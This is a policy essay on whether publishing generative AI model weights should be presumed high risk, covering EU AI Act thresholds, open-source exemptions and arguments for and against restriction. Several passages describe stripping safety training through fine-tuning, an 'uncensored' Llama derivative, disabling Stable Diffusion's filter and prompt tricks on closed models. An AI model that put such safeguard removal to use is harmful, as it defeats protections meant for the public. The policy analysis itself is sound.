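# Whether open release of generative AI model weights should be treated as high risk before any harm occurs

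## Model weights, open release and rules set in advance

Generative AI models produce text, images, sound or code in response to a request. A model's behavior depends mostly on its weights, a very large set of numbers determined by training. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell online access to the model. Others publish the weights, so anyone can download, run and change the model.

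Lawmakers have to decide whether publishing a model's weights should count as high risk before it has harmed anyone. In law, "high risk" products are usually those that a supplier may sell or release only after meeting set duties. One way to put open release in that class is through a presumption, a rule that treats something as established unless the affected party proves otherwise. A developer who wanted to publish weights would then have to show beforehand that the release was safe enough, whereas without the presumption a regulator who wanted to stop the release would have to show that it was dangerous. Much of the dispute is about who has to prove what, and when. Some presumptions are irrebuttable, meaning that no proof can overturn them, and one of that kind would come close to a ban on open release. Raffi Krikorian, chief technology officer of the software organisation Mozilla, writes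 in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) that in the summer of 2026 Washington "debated a ban and declined it".

### What weights are and what it takes to run them

In a 2024 report, NTIA, the telecommunications policy agency of the US Department of Commerce, described weights as the numerical parameters that determine how a model turns an input, such as a user's prompt, into an output. On 20 November 2026 the American company Thinking Machines Lab published the weights of a language model small enough to run on a laptop. The company's *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) reports that the model has 26.4 billion parameters, which take up about 20 gigabytes of memory. The company's researchers loaded the model onto a MacBook Pro with 48 gigabytes of memory and took the laptop on a flight. With the laptop in airplane mode, the model wrote a playable flight simulator in a few minutes.

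Training sets a model's weights. A computer feeds the model examples, measures how far its output is from the desired one, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, repeating this many times. The examples for a language model run to trillions of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026) describes an earlier, larger model with 975 billion parameters, which the company trained from scratch on 45 trillion tokens. Training on that scale takes a great deal of computing power and accounts for most of a model's cost, but anyone who has the finished weights can use the model without repeating the training.

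Running a model, which engineers call inference, means loading the weights into a computer's memory and using ordinary software to calculate an output from them. This requires no contact with the developer. The download page for Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, a much larger Chinese model, lists the few lines of commands that download and start it.

Anyone can download Kimi K3.1 Pro, but hardly anyone can run it at home. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters. 问舟 (2026), in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, a report on a Chinese technology news site, gives the size of the weights as about 5.6 terabytes at a common working precision and about 1.4 terabytes after heavy compression. Even the compressed weights would take up nearly thirty times the memory of the MacBook on the flight. Most people who want to use the model will have to rent computers from a company that owns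 a data centre.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model to change what it does. For example, a group can train a model on text in a language it handles badly, which produces a derivative model with slightly different weights. Other kinds of modification need no new data. Quantisation stores each weight with fewer digits, pruning removes some of the weights, and merging combines several models into one. According to NTIA, such changes typically take far less skill, money and computing power than training a new model, and the gap will probably widen. Further training can still take a lot of computing power, though. Kimi K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of Kimi K3, and Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* attributes the newer model's gains to a large increase in the computing power used for that further training.

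### Open-weight, open-source and closed models

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) defines an open-weight model as one whose weights the public can download. The developer need not publish the training data or code, and may restrict who uses the model (by age, for instance) and for what. All other models count as closed, and people use them through a website or an API, which lets one program send requests to another. Kapoor and colleagues call this split "reductive, but useful". There are also intermediate arrangements, such as giving the weights only to vetted researchers or widening access in stages as the developer learns how people use the model.

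"Open source" is a stricter term than "open weights", although companies and journalists often use it for any model with downloadable weights. Anyone may inspect, change and redistribute the full source code of open-source software. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition for software, has written one for AI that also covers information about the training data. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases in August 2026, and none included all the information about training data that this definition requires. A public consortium in Switzerland has published the weights, data and training code of a national model, but such releases are unusual. A statute that followed the Initiative's definition would therefore cover far fewer models than one that referred to open weights.

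The missing data and code matter a great deal to someone who wants to rebuild a model or find out what it learned from, but less to someone who wants to use or repurpose it. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) therefore argue in *Beyond the Binary*, a report from a Brussels think tank, that regulators should care more about the weights than about any other component. They also put little trust in licences, the legal terms under which a developer publishes a model. Meta's licence for its open-weight models prohibited military use, but people in China allegedly used the models for military purposes anyway. A developer can sue a downloader who breaches the licence, if it can identify and reach them, but the licence doesn't stop the model from running.

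A developer can keep a model closed one week and open it the next. Moonshot AI sold access to Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own apps and API from late October 2026 and promised to release the weights by 4 November. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported on 5 November that they were available. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) described a similar plan for a model with 594 billion parameters. The company would first offer the model only through its own service, then publish the weights about a week later, once outside testers had finished looking for dangerous behaviour. Openness therefore depends on what a developer does with a model, and a rule about open release would regulate the act of publishing the weights. There is a definite point before publication when the developer still has every copy.

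### From developer to user

The developer of a closed model usually runs it, and each request passes through computers that the developer controls or has contracted for. Publishing the weights brings in more parties.

The developer trains the model and uploads the weights to a hosting site, which stores the files and provides them to anyone who asks. The main hosting site is Hugging Face, which had more than 3 million public models by late 2026, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2-5个月* (2026), a Chinese news site's summary of the company's autumn survey. Modifiers download the weights, change them and often upload the result as a new model. The same summary gives a count of over 170,000 models derived from Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba, while Alibaba told Fortune (2026) in August that there were more than 300,000. The two counts presumably use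 different methods, and no one has a complete register because modifiers don't have to publish or report anything.

Cloud companies rent out the computers on which many of these models run. Some firms also host particular open models, so customers can send requests without handling the weights. A deployer builds a model into a product, such as a customer-service assistant or a coding tool, and the product's users may not know which model it contains or who has altered it.

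One company can fill several of these roles. Thinking Machines Lab develops Inkling 2 Mini and also rents out a service for running and fine-tuning it. Customers can instead take the weights and do this elsewhere. The duties discussed in later sections fall mostly on the provider, meaning the person or company that develops a model and makes it available. In an open release, the provider is usually the party furthest from the eventual use. A modifier who publishes a derivative may also become a provider.

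### Five properties of open weights

Kapoor and colleagues trace both the benefits and the risks of open release to five properties that distinguish open-weight models from closed ones. With each property, the developer loses a particular kind of control.

Broader access means that the developer no longer chooses who has the model. It can set conditions, but it has little means of checking whether people follow them. In March 2023, for example, Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA 1 model to approved researchers, and the weights soon leaked onto the open internet. The remaining barriers are the need for some expertise and for hardware that can run the model.

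Because others can customise the weights, the developer also loses final control over how the model behaves. Developers commonly train a model to refuse certain requests, and someone who has the weights can remove those refusals by fine-tuning. Users also trick closed models into giving forbidden answers with carefully worded prompts, and some developers sell fine-tuning as a service, which can weaken safeguards too. But that fine-tuning happens on the developer's system and under its terms, and the developer can refuse a customer. Özcan and colleagues also point to research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safety training through small changes whose effects standard tests often missed.

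Users can run an open-weight model on their own machines without going through the developer. A hospital can therefore use one without sending patient records to anyone, which Kapoor and colleagues count as an advantage in health care and finance, where confidentiality rules are strict. For the same reason, the developer cannot suspend a user's account or refuse a request.

The developer also cannot withdraw the model. It can ask a hosting site to take the files down, which stops new downloads from that site, but existing copies keep working and their owners can pass them on. The French company Mistral AI released its model Mixtral 8x7B through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which users pass pieces of a file directly to each other, so there is no central party to ask. A developer that finds a serious flaw in an open model can only publish a better version and hope that people switch,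 whereas the developer of a closed model can replace it for all its customers at once. NTIA notes that large or heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, which affects how well legal tools such as takedown requests work. By that reasoning, Kimi K3.1 Pro would be easier to suppress than Inkling 2 Mini, which fits on a laptop.

By default, the developer also cannot see what people do with the model. Kapoor and colleagues distinguish between running it on one's own computer, on general-purpose computers rented from a cloud company, and on a dedicated model host such as Together or Amazon Bedrock. A dedicated host knows which models it is serving, so a developer could arrange some monitoring with it, but the developer cannot monitor someone who runs the model at home.

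These five losses distinguish open from closed models to different degrees. Developers of closed models also lose some control over behaviour, so the difference in customisation is one of degree, while the difference in withdrawal is nearly absolute. None of the losses is a harm in itself. The same lack of access that prevents a developer from cutting off a fraudster also prevents it from reading a hospital's records. How much a loss of control matters depends on what the model can do and on what people could already do without it.

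### Rules before release and liability after harm

Ex ante regulation consists of rules that a supplier must satisfy before a product reaches anyone. The approval of medicines is a familiar example. A company with a new drug must supply the evidence by testing it and submitting the results to a regulator. It may not sell the drug until the regulator approves it, even if the drug has never harmed a patient.

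Liability applies after harm occurs. Suppose a shop leaves a wet floor unmarked and a customer slips and breaks a wrist. No official inspected the floor beforehand or had to approve it. The customer can sue the shop for negligence, and to win must generally show that the shop owed its customers reasonable care, that it failed to take that care, and that the failure caused the injury. The prospect of paying damages gives other shops a reason to put out a sign. A legal system can apply both advance rules and liability to the same product. For example, a drug company can still be sued over an approved medicine.

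An ex ante rule for model weights has to take effect before the upload, while the developer can still change the model, delay its release or keep it closed. Liability allows the upload and applies after someone is injured, when a court has to connect the injury to the developer through any parties that hosted, modified or deployed the model.

The comparison with medicines is imperfect because patients take the same pill that was tested in the clinical trial, while modifiers may change a model's weights within days of release. Any test that a pre-release rule could require would cover only the weights as the developer publishes them. NTIA also observed that researchers mostly study models that are already out, so the findings that would justify restricting a model may appear only after its release.

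## What "high risk" means in law, and how the EU came to treat open models

A legislature that wants its rules to apply before model weights are published still has to decide how strict those rules should be. The options range from not regulating publication to banning it, and "high risk" falls between the two.

### Five legal treatments of one model

Suppose a company in Lisbon wants to publish the weights of Tejo, a language model it trained on 15 trillion tokens. Tejo has 70 billion parameters, which is an ordinary size.

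If the company has no special duty, it can upload Tejo whenever it likes. General law still applies, so someone could sue the company for negligence or copyright infringement.

Under a transparency rule, the company must disclose information such as a summary of the training data or an account of what Tejo does badly. A regulator can punish the company if the document is missing or false. But the company may publish the weights even if the document truthfully describes a serious weakness.

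If the law classes Tejo as high risk, the company may publish it only after meeting set duties beyond disclosure. These might include assessing the foreseeable dangers, reducing them and testing the result. In the EU, most makers of high-risk AI systems will check their own compliance and won't need an official to approve the product first.

A prior licence also requires a regulator's approval before the company can release Tejo, so a slow regulator can have much the same effect as a hostile one. Under a prohibition, the company cannot publish Tejo at all, whatever its tests show.

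In law, "high risk" is a separate class from "too dangerous to allow", though people often use the first to mean the second. The consultancy Martel Innovate's *The Special Status of Free and Open-Source Software Within AI Development* sets out the scale in the EU's AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence. The Act prohibits some systems because their risks are "unacceptable". High-risk systems may enter the EU market if they meet a set of requirements, systems with limited risks carry transparency duties, and the rest carry no further obligations. The Act bans certain kinds of social scoring, for example, in which an authority or company rates people on their behaviour and then treats them badly for unrelated reasons. A program that ranks job applicants is high risk, so a company may sell it if it meets the requirements.

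Open release would therefore remain legal, at least formally, if it were classed as high risk. The classification would amount to a ban only if it imposed a duty that nobody who publishes weights could meet. Later sections examine that possibility.

### Presumptions from openness and from capability

Legislators also need a way to decide which models belong in a class, and they could presume that every model with downloadable weights is high risk. If the presumption were rebuttable, Tejo's developer could get Tejo removed from the class by convincing a regulator that it adds nothing dangerous to what people can already download. If the presumption were irrebuttable, Tejo would stay in the class whatever the evidence. The developer could still publish Tejo after meeting the high-risk duties, so an irrebuttable presumption of high risk is milder than one that open release is unacceptable.

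That presumption depends on whether a model's weights are open, so it would cover Tejo and a student's tiny experimental model, but not a far more capable closed model. Its advantage is that it is easy to apply, since anyone can check whether the weights are available for download.

A presumption can instead rest on capability, which would cover powerful models whether or not their developers published the weights, and would not cover the student. Capability is harder to establish than openness, particularly before training has finished, so lawmakers have used training compute as a proxy. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so engineers commonly estimate compute by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of training tokens and then by six. For Tejo that gives 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13), or about 6.3 × 10^24 operations.

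Lawmakers can combine the two grounds, for instance by setting a capability threshold and imposing stricter duties above it on developers who plan to publish the weights. The EU considered several arrangements before it settled on a rebuttable presumption of risk based on capability, with an exemption for open models below the threshold.

### From high risk to systemic risk in the EU

The European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Its draft classified AI systems by intended purpose, such as screening job applicants or scoring people's credit. A general-purpose model fit this scheme poorly because it has no single intended purpose. The same weights can help write a poem or assess a loan application, and the developer may never learn how they are used.

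The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, tried to close the gap in its negotiating position of December 2022. It proposed applying high-risk requirements, which the Commission would later adapt, to general-purpose systems that might be used for a high-risk purpose. A provider could avoid these requirements by excluding, in good faith, all high-risk uses in its instructions. Since almost any capable language model might be used in recruitment or education, the proposal came close to treating models as high risk by default because they were general-purpose.

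Developers and researchers had already objected to earlier drafts. Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, argued in August 2022 that such duties would expose people who released open-source models to legal liability for what others did with them. As a result, he said, fewer people would release models, and control of the technology would concentrate in large companies.

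OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and millions of people were trying it while the European Parliament worked out its position on the Act. In February 2023 the two members leading the Parliament's work, Brando Benifei and Dragoş Tudorache, suggested adding to the high-risk list systems that generate text a reader could mistake for human writing, unless a person reviewed the text and someone took legal responsibility for it. This would have made a chatbot high risk because of the kind of output it produced, regardless of what it was used for. The Parliament's final position did not include the proposal.

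In June 2023 the Parliament voted instead for separate duties on "foundation models", its term for broadly trained models that others adapt. Before release, a provider would have to identify and reduce foreseeable risks, control the quality of its data, test the model, write technical documentation and register the model in an EU database. The text exempted most free and open-source components from the Act, but it applied the foundation-model duties to open and closed releases alike.

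GitHub, Hugging Face, Creative Commons, Open Future and the research groups EleutherAI and LAION replied with a joint paper in July 2023. They asked lawmakers to make the duties proportionate and to distinguish between ways of developing a model. A volunteer project, for example, may have no compliance staff and no customer relationship with its users. They also wanted the Act to make clear that developers could collaborate in public and share components through a repository without taking on a commercial supplier's duties. GitHub and Hugging Face had an obvious interest, since they run sites where people share such work. The point about volunteers doesn't depend on that interest, though it applies less well to a large company that publishes weights to win customers.

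Some governments also changed their position. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy circulated a paper that favoured codes of conduct over binding rules for foundation models. France and Germany each had a promising model developer, Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha respectively. The European Parliament still wanted binding rules.

The negotiators reached a political agreement in December 2023. Providers of every general-purpose model would have some transparency and copyright duties, and providers of the most capable models would have further duties because of those models' "systemic risk". The Act defines this as a risk specific to high-impact capabilities that significantly affects the EU market, through the model's reach or through harm to matters such as public health or security, and that can spread at scale. The Act kept the label "high risk" for AI systems and their uses, so it does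 not class a model with systemic risk as a high-risk product. It treats the two with similar severity, though, since the provider of such a model may release it if the provider meets set duties.

### The exemptions for open systems and open models

Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* lists four provisions that favour open source: Articles 2(12), 25(4), 53(2) and 54(6). Article 2(12) exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences from the Act, unless they are high risk, prohibited, or subject to Article 50's transparency rules for things such as chatbots and deepfakes. The law firm Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024) calls this exemption surprisingly limited. It mainly covers systems on which the Act would impose few duties anyway.

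It also covers systems, while a set of weights is a model, which becomes a system when a developer adds further components, such as a user interface. Article 25(4) doesn't help the Lisbon company either. It exempts suppliers of open-source components from making written agreements with the makers of high-risk systems, but the exemption excludes general-purpose models. If the company publishes only Tejo's weights, the provisions that matter to it are Articles 53(2) and 54(6).

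The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how it will apply the rules for models. As a rule of thumb, a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or produce images or video from text. The Commission allows exceptions in both directions. For example, a large model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose. Tejo's training took about sixty times as many operations as this first threshold, and it can write text on any subject, so it counts as general-purpose.

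The duties then depend on whether the model is free and open-source in the Act's sense, and on whether it carries systemic risk.

| Duty of the provider | Other models without systemic risk | Free and open-source models without systemic risk | All models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
| Documentation for companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
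| An EU representative, if the provider is based outside the EU | Yes | No | Yes |
| A policy for complying with copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A public summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Notifying the Commission, evaluating the model, reducing systemic risks, reporting serious incidents and securing the model | No | No | Yes |

The European Commission gives two reasons why the middle column is shorter than the first. Open models contribute to research and economic growth, and publishing the weights, architecture and instructions for use already provides much of the transparency that the documentation duties are meant to ensure. But the weights do not show what the developer trained on or how it respected copyright, so those two duties remain. The French consultancy inno³ therefore calls the exclusion of open systems "largely formal". That is fair for a small developer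 who expected to be free of the Act altogether, but the exemption does spare a foreign developer from having to find an EU representative before uploading a model.

Many open-weight models won't qualify for the Act's open-source exemption, which requires a licence that lets people access, use, modify and redistribute the model. The Commission reads these conditions strictly. A research-only licence fails, and so does one that requires very large users to get separate permission. Meta's licences for several of its Llama models contained such a term, for companies with more than 700 million monthly users. The Commission does accept specific, proportionate safety restrictions on uses that would pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, as long as the restrictions don't unfairly single out groups of users.

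Charging for the model also ends the exemption. The Lisbon company would lose it by letting academics use Tejo free while charging businesses, or by offering Tejo only on a website that shows visitors paid advertisements. It could still sell optional support, or a premium version with extra features, as long as Tejo itself remained freely available. The company's duties therefore depend on the wording of its licence and how it earns money.

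The rules are lighter for those who modify another developer's model. They normally become providers only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Tejo that is about 2.1 × 10^24 operations, far more than ordinary fine-tuning uses. The European Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach this threshold. A modifier who reaches it has to document only the changes and the new data, unless the original model carried systemic risk. In that case the modified model is also treated as carrying systemic risk, and the modifier must meet the full set of duties.

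The threshold measures the compute used to modify a model, which may have little to do with how dangerous the result is. Someone who removes a model's refusals with brief fine-tuning would normally remain outside these rules. The European Commission's general test is whether a modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. A modification that uses little compute could in principle meet that test, but the Commission's *General FAQ* gives only the compute figure and describes cases where a modifier becomes a new provider as exceptional.

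### The 10^25 presumption and how to rebut it

Article 51 classifies a model as carrying systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has them once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 operations. Tejo is below that threshold, so it keeps the exemption if its licence qualifies.

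Suppose the company then plans a successor, Tejo 2, with 150 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens of training data. The same estimate gives 1.8 × 10^25 operations. Because developers plan their computing use in advance, the European Commission expects them to make this estimate before the main training run begins. The company must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model will pass the threshold, so the Commission may learn of the model months before its weights are finished. According to a recital, one of the explanatory passages before the Act's articles, early notice is especially important for planned open releases because compliance may be harder once the weights are published.

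The company can use the notification to argue that Tejo 2 should be exempt from the classification, but it must produce the evidence. It would supply benchmark results, or forecasts of them if training is still under way. The Commission also strongly advises adding details such as the model's architecture, its training data and the tools it will use. To overturn the presumption, the company must support its arguments well enough to call the presumption "manifestly" into question.

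The European Commission compares a model with the most advanced models at the time of notification, so the standard rises as the field advances. A model that would have led the world in 2024 might be well behind by the end of 2026. The Commission also considers how far a model exceeds the threshold. Tejo 2 exceeds it by less than a factor of two, so forecasts of poor benchmark results could give the company a reasonable case.

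Article 52 in principle allows a provider to concede that its model has high-impact capabilities but argue that the model's specific characteristics keep it from presenting systemic risks. The Commission will not accept existing or planned mitigations as grounds for this argument, because it regards them as part of what the provider of such a model must do anyway. It also gives no example of an argument of this kind that would succeed. In practice, a provider can therefore rebut the presumption mainly by showing that its model lacks high-impact capabilities.

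An objection does not suspend the duties. If the Commission rejects the company's arguments, the duties apply from the moment Tejo 2 met the legal condition. If the Commission accepts them, the duties end when it informs the company, and an open-source Tejo 2 can use the exemption again. The company must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

The Commission can also designate a model that never reached 10^25 operations. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk* reproduces the list of criteria the Commission must consider, which includes the number of parameters and the size and quality of the training data. Other criteria in the Act concern benchmark results and the number of users. Publication of the weights is not a criterion. The provider of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six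 months if it has new reasons.

The EU could still make openness a factor in classification later. Recital 111, which Mishcon de Reya also reproduces, calls for the threshold to be adjusted regularly and says that thresholds could take into account how a provider places a model on the market. The Commission could try to use this to justify a lower threshold for open releases, though Article 51 mentions only technological developments such as better algorithms and hardware. That would be a large step to base on a recital, which explains a law but does not itself impose duties.

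### Why the exemption ends at systemic risk

Once a free and open-source model is in the systemic-risk class, it has to comply with the full list of duties, "open licence or not", as Stan (2026) writes in *Xi pitches open-source AI to BRICS as Beijing weighs curbs*. This follows from the reasons for the exemption. Publishing weights gives outsiders something to inspect, which can substitute for some paperwork, but it doesn't establish that anyone has tested the model for dangerous capabilities or reduce those capabilities.

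The reasoning is less complete for the ordinary documentation duties, which also apply again when an open model poses systemic risk. A published architecture is as visible in a powerful model as in a weak one, and the European Commission says only that an open licence is "not sufficient" to excuse the provider. The better justification is that regulators need an account of the training process and the evaluation results, and they can't get either by downloading the weights.

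The Act does not presume that open release is dangerous. Two equally capable models have the same legal classification whether or not their developers publish the weights, and below the systemic-risk level the open one has fewer duties. The provider of a model with systemic risk must notify the Commission and assess and mitigate the risks, but it doesn't need a licence or other approval to publish the weights. These duties may be much harder to perform when anyone can copy the weights, which is the main way a formally neutral rule could disadvantage open release.

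### What changed by the end of 2026

The 2025 guidelines record how the Commission intends to enforce the Act. They did not amend it, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation. But they settled several practical questions for open developers, including which licences qualify and how much fine-tuning makes someone a provider.

The first large amendment to the AI Act was Regulation 2026/1744, which the EU adopted on 8 July 2026 and published on 24 July, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The consolidated texts on the European Commission's *Article 51* and *Article 53* pages mark no changes, so the 10^25 threshold and the open-source exemption stayed as they were.

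The effects of a fixed threshold change over time. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) described models with systemic risk as the work of a handful of companies. As developers use more computing power, more models that are not among the most advanced exceed 10^25 operations. Their providers must then notify the Commission and, to avoid the classification, argue that the models do not pose systemic risk. Better training methods also let capable models stay under the threshold, and the Commission would have to find these models and designate them as posing systemic risk. Article 51 requires the Commission to adjust the figure when necessary to keep up with the state of the art.

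The amendment changed more for AI systems, postponing most high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 and those for AI inside regulated products to 2 August 2028, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The rules that the Council wanted to extend to general-purpose systems in 2022 have therefore not yet taken effect, while the separate rules for models are already in force. From 2 December 2026, the amendment also prohibits AI systems that generate non-consensual sexually explicit content or child sexual abuse material. An open-source licence does not exempt these systems, because Article 2(12) does not cover prohibited systems.

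The duties on model providers have applied since 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, obtain access to a model for evaluation, require corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) explains. The Commission says it can also request that a model be recalled from the market, though a recall would not reach copies of open weights that people already have. Providers that released a model before August 2025 have until August 2027 to make it comply.

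The Commission's AI Office, which enforces the rules, used its powers quickly. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler reports that the Office sent model providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, with additional questions for those whose models carry systemic risk. Mätzler's law firm represents such providers, and he describes the Office's earlier approach as very cooperative. The requests were not findings that anyone had broken the law.

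It is less clear whether the Office has enough staff for the work. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, written before the amendment passed, cites a Pour Demain report that recommends at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. In October 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) noted continuing criticism of the pace and resourcing of enforcement. Under a rebuttable presumption, officials must be able to assess the rebuttals. Since the duties continue while a provider waits, delay would burden the provider of a weak model more than one whose model plainly belongs in the class.

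### Australia's proposal for all general-purpose models

Australia considered a wider class than the EU adopted. In September 2024 its Department of Industry, Science and Resources published a proposals paper with ten mandatory "guardrails" for high-risk AI, including risk management, testing, human oversight, record-keeping and an assessment of whether the developer had complied.

A product could be classed as high risk because of a known or foreseeable use, judged by its possible effects on matters such as people's rights, health and safety. It could also be classed as high risk because it was a general-purpose model, since nobody can foresee everything that people will do with one. The department defined such models broadly, as those that people can use or adapt for a variety of purposes, and asked the public whether the guardrails should apply to all of them. It also asked whether a technical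 threshold, such as 10^25 or 10^26 training operations, would better identify the high-risk ones.

If the guardrails had applied to all general-purpose models, a model would have been high risk because it was general-purpose, whether or not it was open or unusually capable. Tejo would have been high risk in Australia whether the Lisbon company published the weights or sold access to them, and so would many much smaller models. This resembled the Council's 2022 position, except that a developer could not have avoided the rules by excluding high-risk uses in its instructions.

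The proposal did not become law. In August 2025 the Productivity Commission, the Australian government's economic advisory body, recommended pausing work on the guardrails until the government had reviewed the gaps in existing law. In its National AI Plan of December 2025, the government set aside the mandatory guardrails and chose to rely on existing laws and regulators. A new AI Safety Institute would monitor and test the technology and advise on where those laws fell short.

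## The argument for presuming that open release is too risky

The EU AI Act bases its presumption on capability, so it covers closed and open models alike. A presumption against open release needs a further argument, because it would burden a developer for publishing weights when the same developer could sell access to the model without that burden. The argument has five premises:

1. A developer cannot undo the release of a model's weights.
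2. The developer's safeguards and monitoring do not bind people who hold their own copies.
3. Some models can enable severe harm, or soon will.
4. Releasing a dangerous model by mistake costs more than withholding a harmless one by mistake.
5. The threat of liability after harm deters developers too little.

The conclusion is a rebuttable presumption: a developer who wants to publish weights should have to show beforehand that the release is safe enough.

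### Who has defended it

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023), a paper led by the Centre for the Governance of AI, is the best-known statement of the risks. Its main recommendation is narrower than the conclusion above. Seger and colleagues want governments and developers to accept that publishing the weights of certain very capable models will be too dangerous, at least at first. A developer would first assess the risks, and would default to other ways of sharing the model only if it found serious threats that the benefits did not outweigh. But they also thought it prudent to assume that the next generation of models could be capable enough to cause extreme harm, which comes closer to presuming that open release of the most advanced models is too risky.

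In *How to Regulate Unsecured “Open-Source” AI*, Harris (2023), a former Meta employee who teaches at Berkeley, proposed pausing all new open releases until developers met a set of requirements. One was that removing a model's safety features should cost a bad actor nearly as much as training a similar model from scratch. He conceded that not all open models pose a threat. Developers could rebut his presumption against release, but the standard of proof was very demanding because they would have to demonstrate that nobody could repurpose their model for harmful misuse.

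Özcan and colleagues would make openness depend on "demonstrated safety and contextual risk", with stricter conditions for more capable models. In a shorter article, *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel object that developers now decide for themselves whether to release a model. OpenAI delayed its open-weight model gpt-oss in July 2025 to run more safety tests, in which it fine-tuned the model for malicious tasks. It concluded that gpt-oss was no more dangerous than existing models and released it. Within weeks, the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability without presenting comparable tests.

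Companies that sell closed models have also warned about open ones. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported in July that both companies were raising the risks with policymakers in Washington. It noted that they stood to benefit from closer scrutiny of open models. Critics called this regulatory capture, in which incumbents shape rules to keep out competitors. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company had never advocated a ban and that open models without dangerous capabilities were "a public good". He wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, and thinks whether open ones are riskier "should emerge from testing, rather than be decided in advance". So Amodei accepts several of the argument's premises but rejects the presumption. The companies' commercial interest is a good reason to check their evidence, but it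 doesn't refute the argument, which people with no models to sell also make.

### Whether a release can be undone

Hardly anyone disputes that releasing model weights is irreversible. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats this as a basic fact, and so does Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), although that company publishes its own models. Dries Buytaert, founder of the open-source web software Drupal, would allow publication by default, but in *Responsibility follows control* (2026) he calls irreversibility the strongest argument for restricting a release.

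Releasing a safer version of an open model doesn't solve the problem, because people can keep using the old one. Seger and colleagues point out that ordinary software updates usually benefit the user, while a safety update to a model often removes something it could do before. People who want that function, especially criminals, have a reason to keep the old version.

The main objection is that closed weights can leak too. Seger and colleagues themselves expected frequent leaks, since the weights of most models at the time fitted in files under 256 gigabytes. LLaMA 1 leaked about a week after Meta first shared its weights. A leak is as irreversible as publication. If a closed model had a one-in-five chance of leaking anyway (an invented figure), publishing it would add at most four-fifths of the harm that open weights could cause. But a thief may keep a stolen copy private, whereas a published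 model is available to everyone at once. The possibility of leaks therefore reduces the difference between open and closed models without removing it, and it gives regulators a reason to care about security at closed developers as well.

### Safeguards on copies that others hold

Some safeguards are separate from the weights. The image generator Stable Diffusion came with a filter for unsafe content that users could disable by deleting one line of code, according to Seger and colleagues. Removing refusals trained into a model takes fine-tuning, but only one person has to do it and share the result. Harris describes a Berkeley undergraduate who took 15 minutes to install "Llama 2 Uncensored", a derivative of a Meta model without its safety features, on a laptop. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) says that people can change and redistribute downloaded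 weights beyond the developer's "visibility, influence, or intent".

MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, replies that people can also remove the safeguards of closed models, for example through fine-tuning services, and concludes that open and closed models should face the same safety reviews. He is right that closed models are not secure, but their developers can at least inspect the data customers submit for fine-tuning. A later section considers whether developers can build safeguards that users of open weights can't remove.

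Another reply is that many safeguards lie outside the model. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), which argues against restriction, mentions financial firms that block transactions and fertiliser vendors and other suppliers that control the ingredients of dangerous weapons. These checks apply even to a criminal with a modified model. How much they help depends on the harm. Someone trying to make a pathogen may have to order genetic material from a company that screens its customers, but someone making sexual images of a classmate on a home computer does not need a supplier.

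### Some dangerous models and many harmless ones

The premise about severe harm applies only to some models, and it can hold even if the danger still lies in the future. Seger and colleagues thought in 2023 that existing models had arguably not crossed the threshold for the most extreme risks. Buytaert wrote in July 2026 that he had seen no public evidence of an open-weight model that made mass-casualty harm much easier, though he believed one was only a matter of time. That same month, the UK government's AI Security Institute estimated that the leading open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities, according to *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026). If a closed model gains a dangerous ability to attack computer systems, regulators may therefore have less than a year before an open model has it too.

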